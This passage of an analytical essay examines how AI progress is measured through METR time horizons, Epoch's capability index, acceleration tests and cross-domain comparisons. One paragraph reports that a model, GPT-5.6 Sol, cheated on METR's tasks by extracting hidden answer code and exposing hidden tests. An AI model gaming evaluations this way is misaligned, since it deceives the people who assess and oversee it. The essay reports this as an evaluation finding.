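In January 2026 METR enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and retested 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
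| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours |

In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularization (the penalty for large values in the fit). After the correction, the horizon was 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours.

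To get a rate, METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date, using models that set a record when they came out. The results in January 2026, before the correction, were:

| Period | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite | Yearly growth, new suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
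| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

METR didn't retest GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, so the new figure since 2019 uses the old estimates for those models. The other two rows show how much the rate depends on the choice of tasks. The new suite lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. Measured progress since 2023 became about a quarter faster, although the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty from the old ones.

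METR published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time is a little longer than the 89 days in the January table and much shorter than the seven months in the original paper, but the figures aren't strictly comparable because the update added much longer tasks.

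### Too few long tasks

METR can locate a model's 50% point only if the suite has tasks the model often fails as well as tasks it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, so the data put a reasonable lower limit on its horizon but hardly any upper limit. Lee reports that its horizon was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. He says the interval of 5 to 66 hours is too wide for anyone to tell whether the apparent jump was real.

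The January suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, which narrowed the intervals. Within weeks, however, METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described the suite as nearly saturated. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Only five of the 228 tasks were that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

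Cheating can also make a model's time horizon hard to estimate. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it put code in its trial submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR estimated Sol's time horizon at about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how the analysts treated the runs in which it cheated.

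The highest of these estimates is about 24 times the lowest, a difference of four and a half doublings. At one doubling every 89 days, that is more than a year of progress. The 270-hour estimate comes from extending the fitted curve far beyond the data, since the longest task in the original suite took 30 hours. METR didn't consider any of the three estimates a reliable measure of what Sol can do.

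Writing longer tasks is the obvious remedy, but each one is expensive to build and takes a person days or weeks to attempt. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a METR researcher doubted that colleagues could produce suitable tasks fast enough to keep up during 2026, and guessed that the true horizon on such tasks would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR used only five tasks in its September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, including a contest to train a small language model quickly and a test of judging arguments.

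The November update also added open-ended work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) relays two of the results. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Results like these are informative but harder to turn into a doubling time.

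### Whose hours

The people METR timed came to each task without background knowledge, like new employees or freelancers. Kwa and colleagues had contractors make some fixes to METR's own code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. A task that takes a contractor three hours might therefore take a maintainer 10 to 36 minutes. The AI agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, and worse than the maintainers' times did.

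Smaller choices also affect the estimated task lengths. According to Kwa's list, using the arithmetic mean of the attempt times instead of the geometric mean would raise the estimates by about 25%. Treating a failed attempt as evidence that the task takes longer would raise them further. Kwa wrote that he had no idea whether the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 3.5 hours or 6.5 hours.

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small, biased sample of people and on contrived tasks, so its chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers.

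The complaint about the sample casts more doubt on the horizons than on their growth rate. If every task took half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would halve and the doubling time would stay the same. Only an error that changes with task length would affect the rate. The longest tasks take roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so Kwa expects even such an error to make little difference to the long-run trend.

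Errors in the estimated task lengths could make a big difference over a short period. METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. If those estimates were too long, and the true horizon of Opus 4.5 was 160 minutes instead of 320 while GPT-5's stayed at 214, an apparent gain of 50% between the two models would become a loss. The long-run doubling time is therefore much better established than any claim about the last few releases.

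Witkin's complaint about the tasks is harder to answer. METR's tasks have clear goals, a computer scores them, and they involve no other people or AI agents. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 signs of messiness, such as being novel or having limited resources. Models did worse on the messier tasks than on tidy ones of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on both. This is some reassurance about the trend, though even the messy tasks had automatic scoring. AI companies can train models on anything a computer can score, so Kwa thinks it is hard to design such tasks without overestimating performance at real work. (Horizons also differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and METR's are mostly for software.)

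### Hours and index points

Ho and colleagues compared their capability values with METR's horizons. They fitted a formula to about 60% of the models that had both numbers and tested it on the rest:

horizon in minutes = exp(3.69*C* − 4.58)

Here *C* is the model's capability in the units of their paper. The formula accounts for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. It gives these values for five well-known models:

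| Model | *C* | Horizon from the formula | METR's estimate, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.22 | 37 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2.26 | 43 minutes | 101 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 121 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 181 minutes | 214 minutes |

The formula is off by more than a factor of two for Claude Opus 4, but it captures the overall climb. It also explains why horizons rise exponentially while the index rises in a straight line. At Ho and colleagues' average rate of 0.55 units a year, an index score starting at GPT-4's 1.60 would reach 2.15 after one year and 2.70 after two. The corresponding horizon would rise from 4 minutes to 29 and then to 218. The index gains the same amount each year, while the horizon gains 25 minutes in the first year and more than three hours in the second. Plotted on a logarithmic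 axis, the horizons also form a straight line.

By this formula, a doubling of the horizon corresponds to 0.19 units, or about 4.5 points on the public version of the index. At Epoch AI's recent trend of 14 points a year, the horizon would double about every 3.8 months, close to the 3.6 months in Faisal's article. This assumes the formula still holds for models far more capable than those Ho and colleagues used. Even if it does, the close match isn't evidence about whether capability grows in proportion to the horizon or to its logarithm, because the formula can be used to convert between the two.

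### Is a doubled horizon a doubled capability?

One reason to prefer the logarithm is that the time people need for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty. If so, a model that improves by one step of difficulty every few months will have an exponentially growing horizon, even though its skill is rising steadily. The exponential growth would come from how people's working time depends on difficulty, not from anything special about AI.

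Differences between people follow a similar pattern. An experienced mechanic may take 20 minutes to find a fault that takes a trainee eight hours. The mechanic is 24 times as fast at this job, but few people would call the mechanic 24 times as good. METR's contractors also took many times as long as the maintainers, though much of that gap came from the maintainers' familiarity with the code.

If hours measured capability directly, three months of work on one family of models would count for more than all earlier progress in AI, because the horizon rose by 426 minutes, from 293 for Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. The estimate for Opus 4.6 is very uncertain, but a better one wouldn't remove the problem, because every doubling adds as much as everything before it. Counting doublings gives a much more believable comparison, with 1.3 from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 and 6.4 from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

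Doublings may not be equal steps either. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on all 228 tasks. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. They replaced the straight line with a flexible curve, shared by all the models, that could rise or stay level but not fall. It predicted held-out results better than METR's approach.

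The new curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. In that range, tasks that take people longer are hardly any harder for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lee puts GPT-4's horizon at 4 minutes and that of o1, released in December 2024, at 40 minutes. Most of that increase lies in the flat stretch, so counting doublings probably overstates how much models improved in the 21 months between the two releases.

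Nguyen and Fithian take their difficulty scale from item response theory, so its intervals depend on an assumed curve, as the Epoch index's do. But that assumption is unlikely to have produced the flat stretch. If models succeed about equally often at 3-minute and 30-minute tasks, those tasks can't differ much in difficulty on any sensible scale.

Someone interested in AI's economic value could reply that none of this matters, because employers pay for labour by the hour. On this view, a system that can do a two-day job is worth about twice as much as one that can only do a one-day job, whether or not it is more intelligent.

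The reply works only if horizons track how much paid work AI can do, and they do so only loosely. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one, but an employer would still pay for a thousand hours. So a model with a one-hour horizon might do a huge amount of paid work if the work divides into small pieces, and a longer horizon adds value mainly for work that can't be divided that way.

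Another reason for doubt, according to Kwa, is that doubling a model's horizon doesn't double the share of work it can take over. Even if the model needs help half as often, its mistakes are likely to be more complicated and take longer to fix. He also mentions that when OpenAI tested models on freelance programming jobs, the models' success rates didn't correlate with what the jobs paid. Pay should roughly reflect an engineer's hours, and he couldn't explain the result.

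OpenAI's data on its own research tasks supports the same conclusion. The November 2026 essay *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares this data with forecasts based on METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the horizon on OpenAI's tasks grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The data covers only four months at one company, but people actually needed these tasks done.

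METR has since tried measuring in dollars. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the "expenditure horizon", the budget at which spending on an AI and spending on a person yield the same improvement. METR tested it on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Each 1% gain in speed took people about 16 hours of work, or roughly $2,500, though METR calls this figure very uncertain. Six AI models, starting from a highly optimised entry, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. GPT-5, which could do tasks of more than three hours in METR's suite, made no real progress.

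## Tests of whether progress has sped up

The Epoch index and METR's time horizons both climbed faster after 2024. To check whether such a change is more than noise, researchers fit one straight line to the whole series, then two lines that meet at some date, and compare the results. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a closer fit doesn't by itself show that progress sped up. The two-line model has to improve the fit by enough to justify its extra parameters, or predict later scores better.

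The result of a test for faster progress still depends on the scale. For time horizons, researchers use the logarithm, which rises at a constant rate as long as the doubling time stays the same.

### A break in April 2024

Ho and colleagues ran this test on the frontier models in their index and estimated the date of the break from the data. The estimated date was April 2024, when the slope rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year, a ratio of 1.95. They had decided to count only a ratio of 2 or more as a detected doubling, so the result fell just short. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7.

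Epoch AI repeated the test on the public index, with 17 record-setting models released between December 2021 and December 2025. The best break was on 8 April 2024, when the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year. Epoch compared the fits by AIC and BIC, two standard scores that reward a close fit and penalise extra numbers (lower is better):

| | One line | Two lines |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48.8 | 43.6 |
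| BIC | 50.4 | 47.0 |

The AIC difference amounts to odds of about 13 to 1 in favour of two lines, and the BIC difference to about 6 to 1. These odds are probably a little too high. Both scores count the date of the break as one extra parameter, but it was chosen from 5,000 candidates, which gives the two-line model more chances than usual to fit noise.

Epoch also resampled the data 2,000 times, and two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of the resamples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% range for the speed-up was 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the range for its date was March 2023 to August 2024. The data therefore support a speed-up much more strongly than they support a doubling of the rate.

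Epoch links the break to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, five months after the estimated break and outside its 90% range. This delay counts less against Epoch's explanation than it seems to, because the method forces the two lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump as well as a steeper slope, the lines would meet before the jump. With slopes of 8.3 and 15.5 points a year, a three-point jump would make the estimated break five months too early.

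### How often the test is wrong

Ho and colleagues tested their method on invented data for which they knew the right answer. In one example, 600 models appeared over ten years, each tested on a quarter of 30 benchmarks, and the rate of progress doubled at a set date. With moderate noise, the method detected the doubling within two or three months. Detection took about four times as long when there was eight times as much noise, and it was barely faster when the acceleration was larger.

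With the acceleration removed from the data, the method still detected one in 38% of cases on average. This false positive rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the period observed.

Suppose someone runs the test on 100 periods, progress doubles in speed in 20 of them, and the test detects all 20. It will also give about 30 false positives among the other 80, so only 40% of its positive results will be correct. Ho and colleagues call their detection method ad hoc and recommend using it to flag possible accelerations for further study.

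The 38% isn't the chance that the 2024 break is false, which also depends on how likely a break was beforehand and on the later data. The trial may also understate the problem, because the invented benchmarks became harder at a steady rate, so it couldn't measure how often a change in the kind of benchmark would cause a false alarm.

### Four measures and eight curves

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) goes further by comparing eight curves instead of two and ranking them by how well they predict scores that weren't used to fit them.

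| Curve | Formula (*t* is time in years) | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Global line | *a* + *bt* | Constant |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and other models | Can jump and change speed with reasoning models |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two with a break | Can change speed once |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Speeds up slowly |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Speeds up by the same amount each year |
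| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)^*p*, with *p* > 1 | Speeds up as a power of time |
| Exponential | *a* + *b*e^(*ct*) | Speeds up by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Becomes infinite at a fixed date |

Epoch applied these curves to four measures:

- the ECI
- the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon
- an index built from results on individual mathematics questions
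- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code.

For each measure, Epoch fitted every curve to the data up to an early date and predicted the later scores. It then added one more observation and repeated this. It had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their prediction errors over the next six months. A curve flexible enough to fit noise tends to do badly on this test. Epoch also left out individual models, or blocks of days, to see whether the ranking of the curves changed.

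The first three measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. Overall, the best fit to them came from separate trends for reasoning models and other models, with a one-off jump and then a slope two to three times as steep for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't give a precise growth rate.

That uncertainty matters a lot for forecasts. If the reasoning split is right, progress sped up in 2024 and has been steady since, but if the exponential is right, it is still getting faster. Both count as acceleration, and a few years of data can't reliably distinguish them. The reasoning split also benefits from hindsight, because by 2026 everyone knew that reasoning models had been important. Its success also doesn't show which change was responsible, because in the same few months companies began to use much more computing power when models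 answer questions, and more reinforcement learning, a method that trains models by rewarding success.

A single straight line made the best predictions on WeirdML V2. Epoch suggests that the benchmark's limits may explain this. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and companies haven't concentrated their recent training on such conditions. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so the test could easily have missed a real change in pace.

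Epoch warns that the three measures that sped up rely heavily on mathematics and programming. Companies have worked hard on both, and computers can check the answers, so they suit reinforcement learning well. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much. The three measures also share data. FrontierMath, Mock AIME and the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, all count towards both the ECI and the mathematics index, which partly explains why those two agree.

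### More frequent releases

A busier release schedule can look like faster progress. Suppose AI improves by exactly one point a month, and a company releases its best model once a year. The average score of its best public model then rises by 12 points from each year to the next. At the start of year 2 the company switches to a release every three months:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Yearly gains |
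|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average, holding each score until the next release | 0 | 16.5 | 28.5 | 16.5, 12 |
| Average, joining the releases with straight lines | 6 | 18 | 30 | 12, 12 |

Progress seems to speed up in year 2 in the first row, but only because the public waits less time for each improvement. Connecting the releases with straight lines removes the apparent speedup.

Each release counts as one observation, so periods with many releases also get more weight when researchers fit a curve or average its errors. Epoch therefore prepared its data in four ways. The first version used every model that set a record, and the second used only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants. The third used the best score available on each day, and the fourth used daily values from straight lines drawn between the records, as in the example. Epoch's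 main conclusions held in all four versions, so the frequency of releases probably didn't create the acceleration.

Two related effects are harder to remove. If companies shorten the delay between finishing a model and releasing it, the public frontier moves forward even if research hasn't sped up. Every score also contains some luck, so the highest of 20 scores is likely to be more inflated than the highest of five. Restricting the data to main releases reduces the second effect but not the first.

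### A change in the tests

The rival explanation is that the tests changed. From 2024 on, researchers released many new benchmarks, mostly for mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best.

An index could show a false acceleration if the skills it tests change. Suppose AI's knowledge of facts improves by one unit a year and its reasoning by two, and neither rate changes. An index that tests facts until 2024 and reasoning afterwards will rise by one unit a year and then by two.

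The ECI partly corrects for this. Models that took both kinds of test would have more widely spread scores on the reasoning tests, so the fit would give those tests a steeper slope (a higher discrimination). With a steeper slope, the same gain in score corresponds to a smaller gain in capability. If the rival explanation is right, newer benchmarks should have steeper slopes, and the correction should be incomplete.

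Benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have steeper slopes in the ECI's data, with an average discrimination about 1.5 times that of older ones. The fit penalizes large values, which lowers its estimates of steep slopes, and without that penalty the ratio rises to about 2. If 2 is the right figure, the index would overstate the gaps between recent models by about a third. That would explain part of a 1.85-fold speed-up and leave a speed-up of about 1.4-fold.

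WeirdML also fits this account. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, WeirdML and the original ARC-AGI puzzles are equally difficult on the index, but a model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. WeirdML, the measure that didn't speed up, is therefore a single benchmark with a shallow slope and doesn't combine older and newer tests. In the mathematics index, the hardest level of MATH is the only part that predates 2024, and its discrimination is 30–40% lower than the later parts'.

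METR's suite may contain a similar join between the SWAA tasks, which are single steps, and the HCAST tasks, most of which need many. If a model's success rate on each step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task of ten such steps rises from 35% to 60%. In log-odds, the gain is 0.75 on the single step and 1.03 on the longer task, so steady improvement on single steps would raise scores faster once models had mastered SWAA and moved on to HCAST. The best models seem to have reached that point at about the time the trend steepened.

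METR's curve has only one slope for each model, so its fit is a compromise between the two sets. If Claude Opus 4.6's results are edited so that it passes all the short tasks it failed, its estimated horizon falls by about 25%, because the fitted curve becomes steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. This drop despite better results is good evidence that a single slope doesn't suit the whole suite, though it doesn't show how much of the 2024 speed-up came from the poor fit.

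If both joins distort the trend, the ECI and the time horizons could agree because they share a flaw, but the evidence for this is suggestive at best. Newer benchmarks might have steeper slopes because their questions are closer together in difficulty, which the ECI's fit handles correctly. Epoch gives other possible explanations for WeirdML's flat trend. Even if the ECI has shifted towards measuring reasoning, the shift may be appropriate, since advanced work may depend more on reasoning than simple work does.

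Progress also appears to have sped up on a fixed test, Mock AIME. Every model faced the same questions, so a join between benchmarks can't explain the speed-up before o1. Progress slowed after o1, which suggests a one-off jump rather than a lasting increase in speed, at least in competition mathematics.

### What would tell the explanations apart

Researchers could refit the ECI so that each model's score depends only on benchmarks older than the model. If new reasoning tests caused the break, the refit should shrink or remove it. Researchers could also fit separate slopes for models released before and after each benchmark, or use only benchmarks with similar slopes. Finally, they could rate how much reasoning each benchmark requires and give less weight to those that require the most.

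The natural way to check the time-horizon trend is to estimate it from HCAST alone. In the original METR paper, this gave a steeper overall trend, as expected under the rival explanation. It is more important to know whether the trend still has a break in 2024, but this is hard to determine because early models fail nearly all HCAST tasks.

All these checks discard data, so a break could disappear just because too little data is left to detect it. If the break remained, the rival explanation would be less likely but still possible, since the older benchmarks might have faults too. The speed-up would probably still appear if another common curve were used instead of the logistic. If it didn't, the case for acceleration would be much weaker.

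### Anthropic's slope ratio

Anthropic runs such tests because its safety policy sets a threshold for AI that dramatically speeds up AI research. One sign Anthropic looks for is a doubling in the pace of progress caused by AI itself. In April 2026, it added a test for this to the system card (the published safety report) for Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic built its own version of the ECI, with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. It takes only the Claude models that set a new high, places a break at one of them, and divides the slope after the break by the slope before it. For Mythos Preview it tried the three preceding models as breaks. The notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes from the card's chart, in points a year:

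| Break placed at | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

The ratio of 4.28 depends on a single model, Mythos Preview, which is the only one after the last break. Its score was very uncertain because few benchmarks were hard enough for it. Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. It also refitted the index at each earlier release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The card gives no figures for this check.

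According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, Anthropic had also used the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to set its scale, and corrected the mistake in its next system card. The mistake changed the size of a point on the scale but not the ratios between slopes, because it multiplied both slopes by the same factor.

Anthropic accepted that its progress had sped up but concluded that AI hadn't doubled the pace. Its most direct evidence came from interviews with the staff responsible for the gains, who credited human research, but outsiders can't check this because the details are confidential. Staff also estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because research also needs computing power to test ideas, and that a doubling would take a productivity gain roughly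 ten times as large. Any AI help reflected in the slope up to Mythos Preview must also have come from earlier models.

The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, made a lasting change of slope look less likely. Its card from Anthropic, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, put the trend up to Opus 4.6 at 13.6 points a year on the corrected scale. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line, or about five months ahead of it, but Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above. *Opus 4.7 Part 1* attributes the difference to Mythos Preview's larger size. Opus 4.7 didn't affect the slope ratio, because the test counts only models that set a new high. That rule suits a measure of the frontier, but it means a later model back on the old trend can't lower the ratio.

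In September 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 162.0, with a 95% interval of 158.2 to 169.0. The score was above the older trend but roughly in line with the models since Mythos Preview, and Anthropic saw no further acceleration. The interval is nearly 11 points wide, or more than nine months of progress at the earlier rate, so a modest change in speed would be hard to see. Anthropic also said it had become less confident that AI wasn't greatly speeding up its research, partly because of "early signs of potential acceleration".

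The public index shows no second break so far. Epoch's more recent estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024 is close to the 15.5 it found after the April 2024 break and well above the 8.3 before it.

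## What progress in one field shows about the others

Much of the evidence for rapid AI progress comes from mathematics and programming. Either field can represent AI as a whole only if its gains coincide with gains elsewhere, so that a fast year for programming is also a fast year for law, medicine and driving. Researchers must also have chosen the field for reasons other than its recent progress.

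Progress in a single field can be a very poor guide to general progress, as chess shows. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (Ho, 2025) reports Tamay Besiroglu's calculation of the time horizons that METR's method would have given for chess. AI systems of the early 1990s would have had horizons of hours or days, though they could do very little else. The exact lengths mean little because the calculation uses a speculative link between Elo ratings and human working time, but chess would clearly have suggested far more general progress than there was.

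The choice of which fields to measure can bias an estimate of AI progress even if every measurement is correct. Suppose AI's time horizon doubles every four months in three fields and every two years in seven others. The average across all ten fields is 1.25 doublings a year, or about one every ten months. If researchers write benchmarks only for the three fields where models have begun to succeed, they will find a doubling time of four months. The three benchmarks will also agree with one another, which makes the figure look more reliable than it is.

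### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, is the most direct test of whether fields advance together. METR estimated time horizons on nine benchmarks, mostly from published results. It chose benchmarks that had public scores for many leading systems and some way to estimate how long the tasks take people.

METR's original method needs each model's results on individual tasks, but many benchmarks publish only an overall score. One score can't determine both the horizon and how steeply success falls with task length. For these benchmarks, METR assumed the average steepness from its own suite, where the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task length doubles, and estimated the horizon that would produce the published score.

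Suppose every task on a benchmark takes people ten minutes, and the best score rises from 50% to 80%. The odds of success have then risen from 1:1 to 4:1. If the log-odds fall with task length as steeply as METR assumes, the horizon doubles 2.3 times, from 10 minutes to 50. If they fall twice as steeply, it rises only to 22 minutes. METR found an error of this kind on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, where the approximate method gave faster growth than the more detailed results did.

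The human times are rough too. For MATH, Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For LiveCodeBench he assumed typical times of 8, 20 and 40 minutes for easy, medium and hard problems, based on his own practice for job interviews. METR treats the result for any single benchmark as noisy and puts more weight on the overall pattern:

| Field | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
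|---|---|---|
| Software, mathematics contests and science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months (about 3 on Mock AIME) |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Driving (Tesla) | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | No meaningful doubling time |

Progress wasn't clearly slower than exponential in any of these fields. Computer use was far behind software but seemed to be improving at about the same rate. At one doubling every four months, a 40- to 100-fold gap takes 21 to 27 months to close, which agrees with METR's estimate that computer use was about two years behind. On this evidence, software would be a reasonable guide to how fast AI was improving at computer use, but a poor guide to how much it could already do there.

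Some of that gap may come from a narrow problem. OSWorld, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, examined 550 failures and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. If clicking is the main obstacle, better clicking could close much of the gap in one jump. But models also did badly on WebArena, the other benchmark, which can give them the text of a page instead of an image, so clicking is probably not the whole explanation.

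These figures describe the models of early 2025. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still cites the gap of 40 to 100 times, and METR's page of current time horizons still refers readers to the 2025 comparison.

### The trouble with the driving figure

Tesla's doubling time of 20 months is the main evidence that fields improve at very different speeds, but it comes from weak data. Tesla owners use a website called the FSD Tracker to report how far the car's software drives before a person has to take over. METR converted miles to minutes by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It then multiplied the average time between interventions by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) to estimate how long a car has a 50% chance of driving without one, assuming a constant risk of failure.

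METR points out that Tesla owners may use the software only where they expect it to work well. It also thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo doesn't publish the data needed for the calculation. The figure therefore describes how fast one company's product improved, and the best self-driving cars may have improved faster or slower.

The result also depends on which roads and software versions one counts. Fortune (2025) looked at tracker data after Elon Musk praised the software's exponential improvement. In city driving, the distance between critical interventions had roughly doubled, from 21 miles to 40. The highway starting point included builds from before Tesla replaced hand-written rules with a neural network. When observers counted only the later builds, the improvement was much closer to a straight line.

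*The Tracker Shows a Collapse* covers the data up to May 2026. The distance between critical interventions appeared to rise 20-fold with version 14.1 of the driving software, then fell almost to version 13's level with the next release. A 20-fold rise is 4.3 doublings, or about seven years of progress at METR's rate. Anyone who fitted a trend just after version 14.1 would have concluded that driving was one of the fastest-improving fields.

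### Where task length isn't difficulty

A time horizon makes sense only if tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. METR excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if doubling the task length raised the odds of failure by less than 28% for most models.

Video questions failed this test. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 82% of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67% of questions about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its horizon beyond 1,000 minutes, although the model couldn't do 1,000 minutes of human work. A question about a long video is often no longer than a question about a short one, and a person can skip through the video to find the answer. METR also ran GPT-4o-mini on CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that matter for the answer, and found that even the length of those parts had little or no effect on the model's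 success.

Pay is no better as a proxy for difficulty, as OpenAI's test on freelance programming jobs showed. In such cases, METR recommends tracking the percentage of tasks completed or money earned. That is sensible, but these fields then have no doubling time to compare with the others.

Even where horizons are meaningful, a doubling can mean very different amounts of improvement. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) collected over 60,000 ratings of AI answers to text-based tasks from across the US economy. Experienced workers judged whether a manager would accept each answer without edits. Between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the best models' success rate on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% to just over 70%, a gain of about 0.44 in log-odds.

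In this data, success depends only weakly on task length, with a task ten times as long lowering the log-odds of success by just 0.27. A newer model whose log-odds are 0.44 higher can therefore handle tasks about 43 times as long at the older model's success rate. That is 5.4 doublings of task length in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months, close to the 2.7 months that Mertens and colleagues report. On METR's suite, where success falls much faster with length, the same gain would be only three-quarters of a doubling, which gives a doubling time of 20 months.

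The same rise in success rate can look like progress as fast as that in competition mathematics or as slow as that in Tesla's software, depending on how much task length matters in the field. Mertens and colleagues also give a less dramatic measure of the same progress, the failure rate, which halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. This is probably the safer figure for comparing fields, though it too depends on how demanding the raters are.

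The relation between task length and AI's success also varies between kinds of work. In about half the job families that Mertens and colleagues studied, longer tasks weren't significantly harder for AI, and they conclude that the relation doesn't carry over from one field to another. Average success ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair. The study left out purely physical tasks, so the second figure doesn't measure whether AI can do physical repairs.

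### How fields get into the comparison

Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to screen the tasks and kept those where it estimated that AI would save at least 10% of a worker's time. This makes sense for a study of what language models can do, but it means the results can't show how AI is progressing on work as a whole.

The way benchmarks are designed may have skewed METR's nine toward fields where AI improves quickly. Benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which also makes them easy to train on. METR adds that designers may choose fields where they expect progress in the months after publication. Management and nursing, which it names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, barely feature in the nine benchmarks. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* makes a related point about software, which happens to meet several conditions that help AI agents succeed,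 while other fields meet them only in part.

The nine benchmarks also include very few fields where AI is far behind, so METR says it can't tell whether such fields will catch up or stagnate. Its comparison moderately supports the idea that progress in software accompanies progress in other on-screen work that a computer can check, but it offers very little evidence about the rest of the economy. By one measure that Ho cites, people can do only about 35% of US tasks remotely, and software is a small part of those.

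### The common factor in benchmark scores

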